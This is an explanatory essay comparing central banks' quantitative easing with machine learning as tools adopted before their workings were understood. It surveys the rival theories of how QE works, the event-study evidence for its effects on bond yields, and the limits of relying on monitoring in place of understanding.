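# Quantitative easing as an analogy for machine learning: relying on tools whose workings are poorly understood

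## The comparison between quantitative easing and machine learning

Quantitative easing (QE) is a policy in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds or other assets with newly created money, usually when its short-term interest rate is already near zero. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes. The two are compared because both came into use on a very large scale before specialists agreed on why they work. The comparison can support relying on machine learning before anyone can explain it, but it can also serve as a warning, because QE later ran into trouble.

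### Buying bonds with new money

In ordinary times a central bank steers the economy with a single short-term interest rate, which it cuts when it wants more borrowing and spending. This stops working when the rate is near zero, because savers can hold cash instead. By March 2009 the Bank of England had cut its rate to 0.5% and doubted that further cuts would do much, so it turned to long-term interest rates. *QE at the Bank of England* (Busetto, Chavaz and colleagues, 2022) describes this history.

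The central bank buys government bonds, mostly ones with many years left to run, from pension funds and other investors. It pays with reserves, the money that commercial banks hold at the central bank, and it creates those reserves by an entry in its own books. The extra buying raises bond prices and so lowers the yield, the annual return a buyer gets. A bond that pays £4 a year forever yields 4% to someone who buys it for £100 and 3.2% to someone who pays £125. Rates on mortgages and business loans tend to follow government yields down, and the central bank hopes that households and firms will then borrow and spend more.

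A second route is through the prices of other assets. The Bank of England's public explainer *Quantitative easing* (2020) gives the example of a pension fund that sells the Bank £1 million of bonds. The fund may well use the money to buy shares in search of a better return, which raises share prices too.

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) announced its first quantitative easing programme in November 2008. By the time it stopped buying in October 2014, it had bought about $3.8 trillion of assets, net of sales. *The New Tools of Monetary Policy* (Bernanke, 2020) puts this at roughly 22% of a year's US output. The Bank of England's holdings peaked at £895 billion towards the end of 2021.

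### Training a neural network

Most current machine learning uses neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the result to the next layer. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers.

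Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They typically start out random, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the error as one number, the loss *L*. For every weight *w* it then works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

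Here *η* is the step size. A toy network with one weight outputs *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16, and the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. One more step takes the weight to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.1. After enough steps, the weight settles very close to 3, which gives the right answer. Training a large model repeats the same procedure with billions of weights.

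Training only lowers a network's error on the examples it uses, yet trained networks often do well on cases they never saw. Researchers call this generalisation, and why it happens is a puzzle. Trained networks are also hard to interpret. The economist Markus Brunnermeier told central bankers at their annual Jackson Hole meeting that engineers can record every number that passes through a network and still fail to explain a particular decision from that record (*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, 2026).

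### Bernanke's quip

A remark by Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed through the financial crisis, suggests the comparison. He made it on 16 January 2014, a couple of weeks before he left office, in a public interview at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The interviewer, the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, observed that Bernanke had had a playbook for the panic itself, since the nineteenth-century writer Walter Bagehot had advised central banks to lend freely to solvent institutions against good collateral. Ahamed thought the later effort to revive the economy was different. He had listened that morning to John Williams, president of the San Francisco Fed, and got the impression that there was a little theory to go on but that "we were really operating blind". He asked whether Bernanke had been confident that QE would work.

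Bernanke replied that the problem with QE is that "it works in practice, but it doesn't work ..." The remark drew laughter, according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Central Banking After the Great Recession* (2014).

Bernanke was reversing an old joke in which an economist sees something work in practice and wonders whether it works in theory. Williams had opened a paper with the joke, according to Saft's Reuters column *You must be joking, Mr. Bernanke*. Saft disliked the quip and asked readers to imagine a NASA official saying the same about booster rockets with the astronauts standing beside him. Some standard economic models did predict that asset purchases under quantitative easing would have no lasting effect on prices.

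Bernanke then took much of this back, saying it was a bit of an exaggeration to call the policy wholly new. Japan had already tried some of these measures, he said, and the Fed had learned from the 1930s. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had discussed the basic idea, that a central bank can stimulate the economy by swapping liquid assets for less liquid ones. The Fed had also drawn on academic research and on "our own experiments". A few minutes later he added that the great majority of studies had found QE "at least somewhat effective". In a later book he wrote that "we had a theory of how QE might work", while acknowledging that there was much the Fed did not know. RealClearMarkets' *The Guessing Game* (2023) quotes this passage as evidence of recklessness, but the Fed seems to have had several theories and no way yet to tell which was right.

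William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, had made the same admission twelve days earlier without a joke. In a speech to the American Economic Association, Dudley (2014), in *Economics at the Federal Reserve Banks*, listed questions that his economists still had to answer. One of them began, "We don't understand fully how large-scale asset purchase programs work". The purchases might act on investors' portfolios, by leaving fewer long-term bonds for them to hold, or they might mainly signal that short-term rates would stay low. He took it for granted that they did ease financial conditions. His list also included the design of reference rates and a puzzling fall in unemployment.

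Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), two computer scientists at the Swiss institute EPFL, described deep learning in almost Bernanke's words. They called their paper *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* and wrote that there was "no theoretical explanation of this success". They thought machine learning in general beats hand-written code because many tasks need programs more than a billion bits long, which people cannot write but computers can search for. But they could not find an accepted explanation for why adding more layers helps so much. They conjectured, with supporting examples, that everyday data come from long chains of steps that cannot be shortened by doing the steps in parallel, so a network needs many successive layers to imitate them.

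Machine learning, too, had theories, but the field had not settled on one. Practitioners also joked about this. Irpan (2016), who trained such models, looked forward to the day when theorists would recommend a method for reasons better than "it works empirically". Theory has progressed since, but the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) still described practitioners as far ahead of theorists, and a more recent paper that Stephen Downes quotes claims only that pieces of a theory are "starting to emerge".

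### Effect, mechanism and settled account

"We don't know how it works" can mean several things, as aspirin illustrates. The *effect* of aspirin is the difference between what happens to a headache with the tablet and what would have happened without it. Headaches go away by themselves, so one person's relief proves little, and doctors need trials in which some patients get a dummy pill. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes that produces the effect. Aspirin blocks an enzyme that the body uses to make certain pain-promoting substances. This mechanism was already at work in the first patient who took it. A *settled account* is an explanation of the mechanism that most specialists accept and that predicts new cases, for instance that other drugs which block the same enzyme should relieve pain too. Aspirin had no settled account for most of a century. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*,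 uses it as his example of an answer that people used long before they could explain it.

Bernanke's joke and Dudley's question are both about the lack of a settled account of how QE works, though neither man doubted that it has an effect. Some of the mechanisms are known. Busetto and colleagues list five channels through which QE can lower interest rates, and conclude that the strength of each has varied from one programme to the next. Economists have no agreed way to say how much each channel contributes, and when.

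A central bank's beliefs about how QE works affect which bonds it buys. From 2001 the Bank of Japan ran a QE programme that bought only short-dated bonds. Dudley explained in another speech, published by the New York Fed, that the Bank of Japan believed purchases worked mainly by increasing reserves, and short-dated bonds were enough for that. The Fed and the Bank of England later bought long-dated bonds to lower long-term interest rates. In 2023 Silvana Tenreyro, then on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, called the quantity of reserves "completely incidental" to how QE works.

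### The argument for reliance

The case for relying on machine learning by analogy with QE has no standard published form. Its parts are familiar, and put together they run like this:

1. QE had its intended effects, although economists had no settled account of how.
2. Machine learning succeeds at many tasks, although researchers have no settled account of why.
3. It was reasonable to use QE, because central banks measured its effects, watched them as they went along, and could adjust the policy.
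4. Machine learning resembles QE in those respects.

Therefore people may reasonably rely on machine learning under the same conditions.

The conclusion applies only to people who can measure a model's errors and switch it off. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which substitutes measurement, monitoring and adjustment for understanding. The Bank of England's practice fits this description fairly well. Its policy committee reviewed the target for the Bank's bond holdings at every meeting, and Bank staff and outside economists studied each round of quantitative easing.

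Premise 1 is less secure than Bernanke's quip suggests. The economist John Cochrane, in his slides *QE and ZLB* (2018), responded to it by asking, "Works at all?" Even sympathetic reviewers such as Busetto and colleagues, who find good evidence that QE affects interest rates, call its effect on output and inflation much harder to quantify. They had five British episodes to study, all launched during economic shocks, which made it difficult to separate the effect of the policy from that of the shock. In May 2025, Tenreyro and Wazzi told a Fed conference, in *Unconventional Policy Tools at the Fed*, that the design, transmission and effectiveness of these tools still needed assessment.

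Premise 3 also omits Bernanke's argument that quantitative easing was necessary. He said at Brookings that the economy needed more help, but short-term rates had been effectively zero since December 2008 and the usual tool of cutting them was exhausted. Trying an untested tool seems more reasonable in that situation. People who adopt machine learning sometimes have no workable conventional method left, but often they do.

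### The warning

The opposite reading shares premises 1 and 2 and is based on QE's later history. On this view, a gap in understanding does little harm while conditions stay the same but causes serious problems when they change or when the tool has to be withdrawn.

The Fed experienced this in 2013, when Bernanke hinted that the purchases might slow. Over the following months, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by nearly one percentage point, even though the Fed was still buying. Traders named the episode the "taper tantrum". In a summary of his 2020 lecture, Bernanke took it as a sign of how strong the signalling channel was, because investors had interpreted the hint about bonds as news that short-term rates would rise much sooner. Signalling was half of Dudley's open question, and the market's reaction happened to provide some of the answer.

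Withdrawing QE raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. A 2021 Bank of England evaluation found that QE had lasted longer than anyone first expected, with repeated new rounds and no reductions. The Bank's twelve years of experience therefore supported the word "adjustable" in premise 3 only for increases. When the Bank began to shrink its holdings in 2022, its chief economist, Huw Pill, cautioned in his foreword to the study by Busetto and colleagues against estimating the impact by reversing the sign of the old results.

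At Brookings in 2014, Bernanke described capital losses on the Fed's bonds as more a public relations risk than an economic one, and in 2020 he still thought the danger had never been high. Then inflation surged, central banks raised interest rates steeply, and both the Fed and the Bank of England lost money on their portfolios. These losses support the warning less well than the taper tantrum does. Everyone involved knew that bond prices fall when rates rise, but they misjudged how likely a steep rise was, which is different from not knowing how QE works.

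Brunnermeier gives an example in which the same turn in interest rates causes a machine learning system to fail. Suppose a firm trains a trading system to earn good returns for the risk it takes, using data from the decades in which rates were falling. Holding long-term bonds paid off throughout that period, so the system may just learn to hold them. The firm couldn't tell from the results whether the system had learned anything more. When rates start to climb, the system still does what it learned to do competently, but the firm loses money. Measuring and monitoring the system, the safeguards in premise 3, would have shown good results until rates turned.

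## Why theory said quantitative easing should not work, and the rival accounts of how it does

Economists had no settled account of how QE works, but they had a well-known argument, called Wallace neutrality, that it should not work at all. According to this argument, the size and composition of a central bank's balance sheet have no effect on inflation or employment. Farmer and Zabczyk, writing on the Bank of England's staff blog in 2016, took Bernanke's joke as a reference to it. The rival accounts of how QE works depend on different parts of this argument being wrong.

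### Wallace's neutrality theorem

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, under ideal conditions, a company's total value does not depend on how it divides its funding between shares and debt, because investors can undo any mix by adjusting their own portfolios. *A Modigliani-Miller Theorem for Open-Market Operations* (Wallace, 1979) applied the same reasoning to the government's open-market operations, in which a central bank buys or sells assets. The paper first appeared as a Minneapolis Fed staff report, and the *American Economic Review* published it in 1981.

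Suppose a household owns £100 of long-term government bonds, which may gain or lose £10 over the next year. The central bank buys £40 of them by paying reserves to the household's bank, which credits the household with a deposit. The household now has £60 of bonds and £40 of safe money. If bonds lose a tenth of their value, the household loses £6 and the central bank loses £4. Central banks pay their profits to the treasury, so the treasury receives £4 less and raises taxes by £4 to make up the difference. The household ends up £10 poorer, just as it would have been without the purchase.

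| | Bonds fall by a tenth | Bonds rise by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase: own bonds | −£10 | +£10 |
| After the purchase: own bonds | −£6 | +£6 |
| After the purchase: taxes | −£4 | +£4 |
| After the purchase: total | −£10 | +£10 |

A household that foresees the taxes will treat the central bank's £40 of bonds as if it still owned them. It is willing to sell £40 of bonds at the old price, because the sale does not change its financial position. This extra supply matches the central bank's extra demand, so the yield does not move. The household is no richer or safer than before, so it has no reason to spend more, and output and inflation do not change either.

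This example follows *The relevance or irrelevance of asset purchase programs* (Benigno, 2016), where the loss reaches households through taxes. *Do Central Bank Balance Sheets Matter?* (Sims, 2014) instead describes Wallace as assuming that the treasury leaves taxes and transfers unchanged, and that the central bank's losses change only how much the treasury borrows and when. Either way, investors can restore the risks they bore before by trading.

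That trading matters once there is more than one household. Suppose Ann owns all £100 of the bonds and Bob owns none, but they split any tax bill equally. After the purchase, Ann stands to lose £8 (£6 on her bonds and £2 in tax) and Bob stands to lose £2. Bob can offset this risk by borrowing £20 of bonds and selling them to Ann. This short sale earns him £2 if bonds fall. Ann then stands to lose £10 again, and Bob nothing.

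So the theorem needs quite a lot to be true:

- The government passes the central bank's gains and losses on to the public, and the public foresees this.
- Everyone who will bear those gains and losses can trade bonds today, and can borrow or sell short as much as they like.
- People value a bond only for the spending it will pay for, and nobody needs ten-year bonds as such.
- Reserves offer no convenience that short-term government bonds lack.
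- The purchase does not change what the central bank or the treasury will do later.

Wallace later attributed economists' disagreement about open-market operations to their different assumptions. *Ricardian Equivalence and Money Dominated in Return* (1985) lists three differences: which measure of the government deficit economists hold fixed, how much they assume people differ from one another, and how they explain why anyone holds money that pays less than bonds.

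The assumption about reserves comes closest to being true when the short-term interest rate is near zero, as it was when central banks turned to QE. It looks like the weakest assumption because people ordinarily accept a lower return on money, which is useful for payments. But when the rate is near zero, people have all the money they want for payments, and an extra pound is no more useful than a short-term bond.

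### Eggertsson and Woodford's version

Eggertsson and Woodford made that last point in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2003). They were writing about Japan, where the central bank's overnight rate had been close to zero for years. The monetary base, which is currency plus reserves, had more than doubled relative to the size of the economy since the early 1990s, with little apparent effect on spending.

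Their model is more realistic than the household example. Firms change their prices only now and then, so a fall in demand can cause a slump, and risky assets pay a premium. The price of an asset in such a model follows a standard formula:

price today = average over possible futures of [ *β* × *u*′(*C*later) / *u*′(*C*now) × payoff ]

Here *C* is the household's consumption, *u*′(*C*) is the value it puts on a little more consumption, and *β* is a number slightly below one that reflects impatience. An extra pound is worth more to people in hard times, so a bond that loses value in hard times sells for less. A purchase could raise a bond's price only by changing what the bond pays or how much the household consumes in some possible future.

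Eggertsson and Woodford proved that purchases do neither. In their model, two quantities drop out of all the equations that determine prices, output and interest rates when the interest rate is zero: the amount of money beyond what people need, and the list of assets the central bank holds. The only policies left in the equations are the rules for how the central bank sets short-term rates, now and later, and how total government debt grows. Purchases can matter only if they lead people to expect a change in one of these rules.

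The two economists thought the Bank of Japan should act despite this. A central bank whose interest rate is at zero can still promise to keep rates low after the economy has recovered, and people who believe the promise will spend more now. They also allowed that purchases might have some direct effects in the real world, but "it seems unlikely that they should be large". They cited Operation Twist, an American attempt in the early 1960s to push long-term rates down relative to short-term ones, which most economists thought had achieved little. The falls in yields after the Fed's first QE announcements look too large to fit this view, unless they were mostly due to changed expectations about policy.

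### Accounts in which purchases change expected policy

The signalling account keeps all but one of the theorem's assumptions, dropping the one that purchases leave future policy unchanged. The yield on a ten-year bond is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for committing their money for so long. If a purchase persuades investors that the short-term rate will stay at zero for one more year, when they had expected 2%, the ten-year average falls by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points.

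Benigno argues that buying bonds can make a central bank's promise to keep rates low more convincing than a plain statement would. A central bank with a large stock of long-term bonds loses money when it raises rates, so if it also wants to avoid asking the treasury for help, it has a reason to keep them low. He concedes that a central bank whose promises people already believed could skip the purchases.

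Krishnamurthy (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that the effects of quantitative easing are largest in the market where the central bank buys. Signalling alone can't easily explain that. All yields of the same maturity depend on the same future short-term rates, so if quantitative easing worked only through signalling, it would not matter much which bonds the central bank bought.

A second account also works through expectations, in this case about whether the new money will be permanent. At a zero interest rate, swapping reserves for short-term government bonds does almost nothing if people expect the central bank to reverse the swap later. If they expect some of the new money to stay in circulation for good, they should also expect prices to rise eventually. That lowers the cost of borrowing after inflation, so people spend more today. David Beckworth's *Three Views of QE* (2026)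 sets out this view, drawing on conversations with Scott Sumner, a fellow economist who holds it. The mechanism needs the treasury's cooperation, because people won't expect higher prices if they think future taxes will take all the new money back.

Beckworth uses this account to explain why total dollar spending in the United States never returned to its previously expected path after the 2008 crisis, but did return to it and overshot in 2020–2022. Both periods had large-scale QE, but in the second the government also sent out huge transfers that, Beckworth argues, the public regarded as permanent. The comparison is suggestive, but the two slumps had different causes, and transfers on that scale would probably have raised spending under most theories. Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib, rejects the approach altogether because he regards the Fed as "just another bank", too small for its portfolio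 decisions to have much effect on the economy.

Accounts based on expectations can predict that purchases will raise long-term yields rather than lower them, by convincing people that growth and inflation will pick up. Glasner (2015), in *Bernanke's Continuing Confusion about How Monetary Policy Works*, found both predictions in Bernanke's memoir. Bernanke wrote that the Fed bought bonds to bring long-term rates down, and that one announcement in 2009 cut the ten-year yield from about 3% to 2.5% in a day. He then described its rise above 4% that summer as "a sign of success". Both can be true, since the announcement could lower yields on the day and a recovery could raise them later. But if a fall and a rise both count as success, we cannot tell from yields alone which account is right.

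### Accounts in which the risk does not come back

The Fed's own explanation, as Selgrad (2024) reports it, was *portfolio balance*: investors who sell it their government bonds buy similar securities instead, much as the pension fund in the Bank of England's example bought shares. The standard modern model is by Dimitri Vayanos and Jean-Luc Vila. It has two kinds of investor. Some have a preferred habitat, meaning that they want bonds of a particular maturity regardless of small differences in yield, as a pension fund does when it has to pay pensions in thirty years. The others are arbitrageurs, traders who buy whatever maturity looks cheap and so connect the markets. Arbitrageurs dislike risk, and for a single kind of bond they demand a premium of

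premium = *γ* × variance of the bond's return × amount held

where *γ* measures how much they dislike risk. If arbitrageurs hold £100 of bonds and require a premium of 1 percentage point, and the central bank buys £40, they hold £60 and require only 0.6 points. The possible £4 loss in the earlier example still falls on taxpayers, but the traders who set the price don't take it into account. The model therefore drops the assumption that the people who price bonds foresee and offset the later taxes. The economist Joseph Gagnon argued, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Joe Gagnon Debates Michael Woodford, Ben Bernanke, and Others* (2013), that this assumption asks too much of investors. They may well react to an announcement of bond purchases, he wrote, but that doesn't show that they work out what the purchases will do to their taxes in the distant future.

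On this account, yields depend on how much risk the central bank removes, so it should make no difference whether the bank pays for long-term bonds with new reserves or with short-term bonds from its own portfolio. Eggertsson and Woodford had already argued that even if some institutions must hold long-term government bonds, and a shortage lowered the yield on those bonds, a company would not necessarily be able to borrow more cheaply to build a factory. Later evidence partly supports them. Company bond yields fell on the days of the main QE announcements, but by less than government bond yields.

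A related account focuses on how much risk banks, dealers and hedge funds can bear. In a crisis they may be unable to take on more at any reasonable price, so buying their bonds has an unusually large effect. Krishnamurthy's review supports this account, finding that QE had its greatest effects during financial distress. Sims accepted that Wallace's argument fails in such conditions, because when fear of default is widespread, people cannot make the trades that would undo the central bank's purchases. He was more doubtful about QE after 2009, when markets had calmed. He thought its direct effect on long-term rates was perhaps 20 basis points, and that signalling had probably mattered more.

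Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2024), in *Asset Purchase Rules*, added the idea of insurance. Suppose investors expect a bond to fall from £100 to £80 in a crisis. They then learn that the central bank will buy bonds in crises, so they now expect it to fall only to £90. The bond is safer, so they will pay more for it now, even if no crisis comes and the central bank buys nothing.

To estimate the size of this effect, Haddad and colleagues fitted a model of the Vayanos–Vila type to American data from before QE. They then added a rule under which the Fed buys a third of any increase in government debt and sells when debt falls. In the model, the Fed's presence in the market lowered the ten-year yield by about 115 basis points. About 40 of these came from the bonds it had bought, and the other 75 from what investors expected it to do in future. They isolated the 75 by setting the Fed's average purchases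 to zero, so that in the long run it sold as much as it bought.

Some market evidence fits the insurance account. The price of an option depends on how much investors think an asset's price could swing. On the main QE announcement days, the swings implied by some options on long-term interest rates shrank by more than 30%, even for options that ran for ten years. Investors seem to have concluded that the Fed would steady the bond market for a long time. Later announcements moved yields much less. Haddad and colleagues explain that investors already expected purchases, and that bonds had become safe enough for private traders to absorb new supply more readily.

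The division into 40 and 75 still depends heavily on the model. Haddad and colleagues left signalling out of their model because earlier studies had found it fairly minor, but Sims thought it the most important channel. A model that included it could divide the same fall in yields quite differently. Their model also produced a smaller drop in the volatility of bond prices than they found in the data.

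Farmer and Zabczyk drop the assumption that everyone can trade. An investor can undo the central bank's purchase by selling bonds short, but someone who has not been born yet can't. Their model has two periods. Workers live through both, and entrepreneurs arrive only in the second, too late to insure themselves against booms and slumps. Prices in the second period can be high or low simply because people expect them to be, and Farmer and Zabczyk suggest that an influential newspaper column might be enough to shift those expectations. The price level changes the real burden of the government debt that entrepreneurs inherit. The central bank can shield them from these swings by making the trades they would have made themselves, swapping shares for debt. Farmer and Zabczyk warn that this result depends on unrealistic assumptions. They are more confident that central banks should buy and sell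 assets to calm markets when shifting beliefs cause the volatility.

Woodford, too, later built a model in which QE works, by dropping the assumption about reserves. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he argued that QE increases the supply of safe assets, which lowers the premium investors pay for safety and leads banks to issue less of the short-term debt that can make a financial system fragile.

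### Williamson's objection and Kimball's reply

A paper by Fed staff divided bond yields into components and credited QE with lowering one of them, the term premium. In *Ben Bernanke and the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, the economist Stephen Williamson (2013) accepted that signalling could work but rejected the staff paper's other explanations. He argued that banks and other private firms already turn long-term assets into short-term ones, so QE should help only if the Fed does this better, which nobody had shown. He thought Vayanos and Vila had assumed what they needed to explain, because the investors in their model simply prefer certain bonds. He also applied Wallace's reasoning to the claim that the Fed removes risk. If the Fed holds riskier bonds, its payments to the treasury become riskier, and the public ultimately bears that risk.

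Williamson's main complaint was that the Fed lacked a structural model, one that derives bond yields from the behaviour of investors, banks and the central bank, and that holds both before and after the crisis. Without one, he said, he could not tell what the Fed's estimates measured. The term premium was just what remained after subtracting expected inflation and expected short-term rates from a bond's yield. He noted that the research to justify QE came after QE had begun, and he called the Fed's rationalisations "mumbo-jumbo".

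The economist Miles Kimball answered Williamson in a blog post and returned to the argument in a 2013 Quartz column, *Even economists need lessons in quantitative easing, Bernanke style*. He agreed that QE does nothing in models without frictions, the obstacles that keep traders from borrowing freely and deciding perfectly. In those models, traders do the opposite of whatever the Fed does. But then QE has no side effects either. Any dangers exist only in a world where QE works, so a critic can't use a frictionless model to show that it is useless and also warn that it is dangerous.

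Kimball also thought partial frictions explained why QE had to be so large. Real traders undo some of what the Fed does, so it has to buy trillions of dollars of bonds to get a moderate effect. He thought the Fed should have bought two or three times as much early in the recession, and that buying company shares and corporate bonds would have been more powerful.

Kimball's point about dangers is right, but it does not answer Williamson's complaint. It shows that some friction must be at work if QE has an effect, but not which one. The benefits and dangers could come from different frictions and could differ in size. Kimball's argument also applies to QE's supporters, who cannot cite its success as evidence against Wallace's theorem and then rely on the theorem to show that QE is harmless.

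### What to buy and what to promise

Having several theories is better than having none, even though economists dispute how much each one explains. Most of the accounts are compatible, so several mechanisms could operate at once. Central bankers can also check whether Wallace's assumptions hold. If traders can borrow freely and nobody expects policy to change, a purchase will probably have little effect, but if markets are seizing up, it may have a large one. So premise 1 of the argument for reliance is true, but it does not mean that the Fed was buying bonds with no idea of what might happen.

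The relative importance of different mechanisms may also change within a single programme. D'Amico, Gillet and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Ended Treasury Purchases*, studied the Fed's purchases from March 2020 to March 2022. In the first six months, when the aim was to repair a disrupted market, the buying itself had significant effects and helped to correct the prices of mispriced bonds. Later, when the aim was to stimulate the economy, the Fed's total holdings mattered more.

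A central bank still has to decide what to buy and what to say about it, and the accounts lead to different advice.

| Account | What to buy | What to promise |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Bonds that would lose value if rates rose | Low short-term rates for longer |
| Portfolio balance | Long-term bonds, or whichever assets have yields the bank wants to lower | To hold them for a long time |
| Insurance | Long-term bonds, in bad times | To buy again in the next crisis |
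| Partly permanent money | The choice matters little | Never to reverse part of the purchase |
| Farmer and Zabczyk | Shares as well as bonds | To offset swings caused by shifting beliefs |

The accounts also differ on timing. *Optimal Quantitative Easing and Tightening*, a Bank of England paper, uses a model with portfolio-balance frictions in which bond purchases and the short-term interest rate are perfect substitutes. In the model of Haddad and colleagues, a central bank that buys when the short-term rate is low and sells when it is high does not lower long-term yields, and may raise them slightly. They found that purchases work when they respond to the term premium instead.

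The accounts disagree most sharply about whether the central bank must permanently keep some of the bonds it buys. Haddad and colleagues estimated the insurance effect for a central bank that sells as much as it buys, so the effect does not require the bank to keep any. It depends on investors trusting the bank to return in the next crisis. In Beckworth's account, a promise to sell everything later would remove most of the effect on spending. Yet he also recommends a credible plan for complete withdrawal once conditions return to normal, which is hard to reconcile with his view that QE works best when people expect part of it to last. Announcing such a plan when purchases begin would do little to weaken the stimulus if the insurance account is right, but could undo much of it if Beckworth's is.

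## How the effects of quantitative easing are measured, and what has been found

Whether QE "works" depends on which outcome is measured. A central bank buys bonds to lower bond yields, which is meant to raise output and employment and, through them, bring inflation up to target. QE's effect on each of these is harder to measure than its effect on the one before. Bond yields change by the minute, so researchers can measure how they moved within hours of an announcement. Output and prices respond over a year or more, during which tax changes, oil prices and trouble abroad also affect them.

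Suppose output falls by 3% in a year when the central bank is buying bonds. QE may have done nothing, or output might have fallen by 5% without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without QE, so every method has to estimate it.

### Event studies of bond yields

An event study uses the yield just before an announcement to estimate what the yield would have been without it. Researchers pick the days on which the central bank gave news about its purchases, measure how much the yield changed on each, and add up the changes. This makes sense because bond traders act on news at once. If a central bank announces that it will buy bonds next month, traders buy them today, and the yield falls before the bank has bought any.

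The total can depend heavily on which days the researcher counts and how long each window lasts. In this invented example, a central bank makes three announcements. The figures are changes in the ten-year yield, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Announcement | One-day window | Three-day window |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will buy £200 billion of bonds | −30 | −20 |
| It raises the total to £300 billion | −20 | −15 |
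| It extends the programme by six months | −10 | +5 |
| Total | −60 | −30 |

Measured over one-day windows, QE lowered the yield by 60 basis points. Suppose the bank also published the minutes of a meeting, from which traders learned that some committee members wanted to stop buying, and the yield rose by 30 basis points that day. A researcher who counts the minutes as an announcement gets a total fall of only 30, as does one who ignores the minutes but uses three-day windows. Both choices are defensible, because the minutes contained news about purchases and a longer window gives traders time to work out what an announcement means. However, a longer window also lets in more unrelated news.

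*Large-Scale Asset Purchases by the Federal Reserve* (Gagnon, Raskin and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to the Fed's first programme, which bought more than $1.7 trillion of assets between December 2008 and March 2010. It used one-day windows around eight announcements. Over those eight days, the ten-year government yield fell by 91 basis points. More than half of that fall, 47 points, came on 18 March 2009, when the Fed committed to buying long-term government bonds. Yields on mortgage bonds fell by 113 points, and those on a group of corporate bonds, which the Fed was not buying, fell by 67.

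Gagnon and colleagues made three assumptions, which they called strong. They assumed that the eight announcements included everything that changed investors' expectations about the size of the purchases. They also assumed that the windows were long enough to catch the full effect but short enough to keep other news out, and that prices moved when investors changed their expectations, not when the Fed later bought the bonds. The second assumption clearly fails for 16 December 2008. The yield fell by 26 basis points that day, but the Fed also announced in the same statement that it was cutting its short-term rate almost to zero. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledged that no window is short enough to separate two pieces of news in the same statement.

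Their estimate depends heavily on which days they count. When they added the other 15 days on which the Fed's policy committee issued a statement or minutes, the total fall in the yield shrank from 91 basis points to 55. Over the whole period from late November 2008 to the end of March 2010, the yield rose by 50 basis points.

The ten-year yield typically moved by about 8 basis points a day in this period, as measured by the standard deviation of its daily changes. If each day's change is independent of the others, the yield would typically rise or fall by a total of about 8 × √8, or 23 basis points, over any eight days, and by about 8 × √23, or 38 basis points, over any 23 days. A fall of 91 basis points over eight days is therefore hard to explain by chance, provided the researchers did not pick those days because yields had fallen on them. Chance could more easily explain a fall of 55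 basis points over 23 days.

### The sceptics and Bernanke's reply

*A Skeptical View of the Impact of the Fed's Balance Sheet*, published in 2018 by the economists David Greenlaw, James Hamilton, Ethan Harris and Kenneth West, argues that event studies exaggerate the effects of QE. Money and Banking's *Relying on the Fed's Balance Sheet*, which discusses their work, also describes a more general difficulty. When officials announce more stimulus, investors may conclude that the economy is in worse shape than they had thought. Bad economic news lowers yields too, so an event study could attribute to QE a fall caused by pessimism.

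Bernanke answered two of the sceptics' arguments in his 2020 lecture. One is that later programmes had much smaller effects. The ten-year yield fell by only 18 basis points on the two main announcement days of the Fed's second programme, in 2010. This may mean that QE works only when markets are in a panic, and so is not much use in an ordinary recession.

Bernanke replied that investors had seen the later programmes coming. Before the 2010 announcement, bond dealers surveyed by the New York Fed put the chance of new purchases at 88%, and they expected a bigger programme than they got. Most of the fall in yields would then have happened before the window. The European Central Bank's first large programme, in January 2015, raised the same problem. Average ten-year government yields in the euro area fell by about 10 basis points on the announcement. The economist Roberto De Santis used the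 number of news stories about QE to measure investors' expectations, and estimated a fall of 63 basis points over the preceding and following months combined. This measure is crude, but the sixfold difference shows how much an event study can miss.

A 2013 test by Cahill and colleagues avoids the problem by comparing bonds with one another. When the Fed announced its second programme on 3 November 2010, the New York Fed also published a list of the maturities it planned to buy. Bonds with ten to thirty years left would make up about 6% of purchases, compared with 15% in earlier rounds, a drop dealers had not expected. Yields on those bonds rose relative to yields on shorter ones. All the bonds were exposed to the same economic news that afternoon, so the purchase plan is the most likely reason for the difference. Cahill and colleagues found similar effects in other programmes, with no sign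 that they weakened over time.

This is probably the best evidence that bond purchases move yields, and it does not depend on markets being in a panic. But it compares the yield on one bond with the yield on another. It would not show a fall that was equal across all bonds, so it cannot give the total effect.

Sceptics also argue that the effects wear off within weeks or months. Bernanke thought this implausible, because traders who expected yields to bounce back could make money by betting on it. The economist Christopher Neely tested statistical models that predicted such a reversal, and found that they forecast prices less well than assuming that tomorrow's price would equal today's. This is good evidence against a quick, predictable reversal, but a slow one would be harder to detect because yields routinely move by 8 basis points a day.

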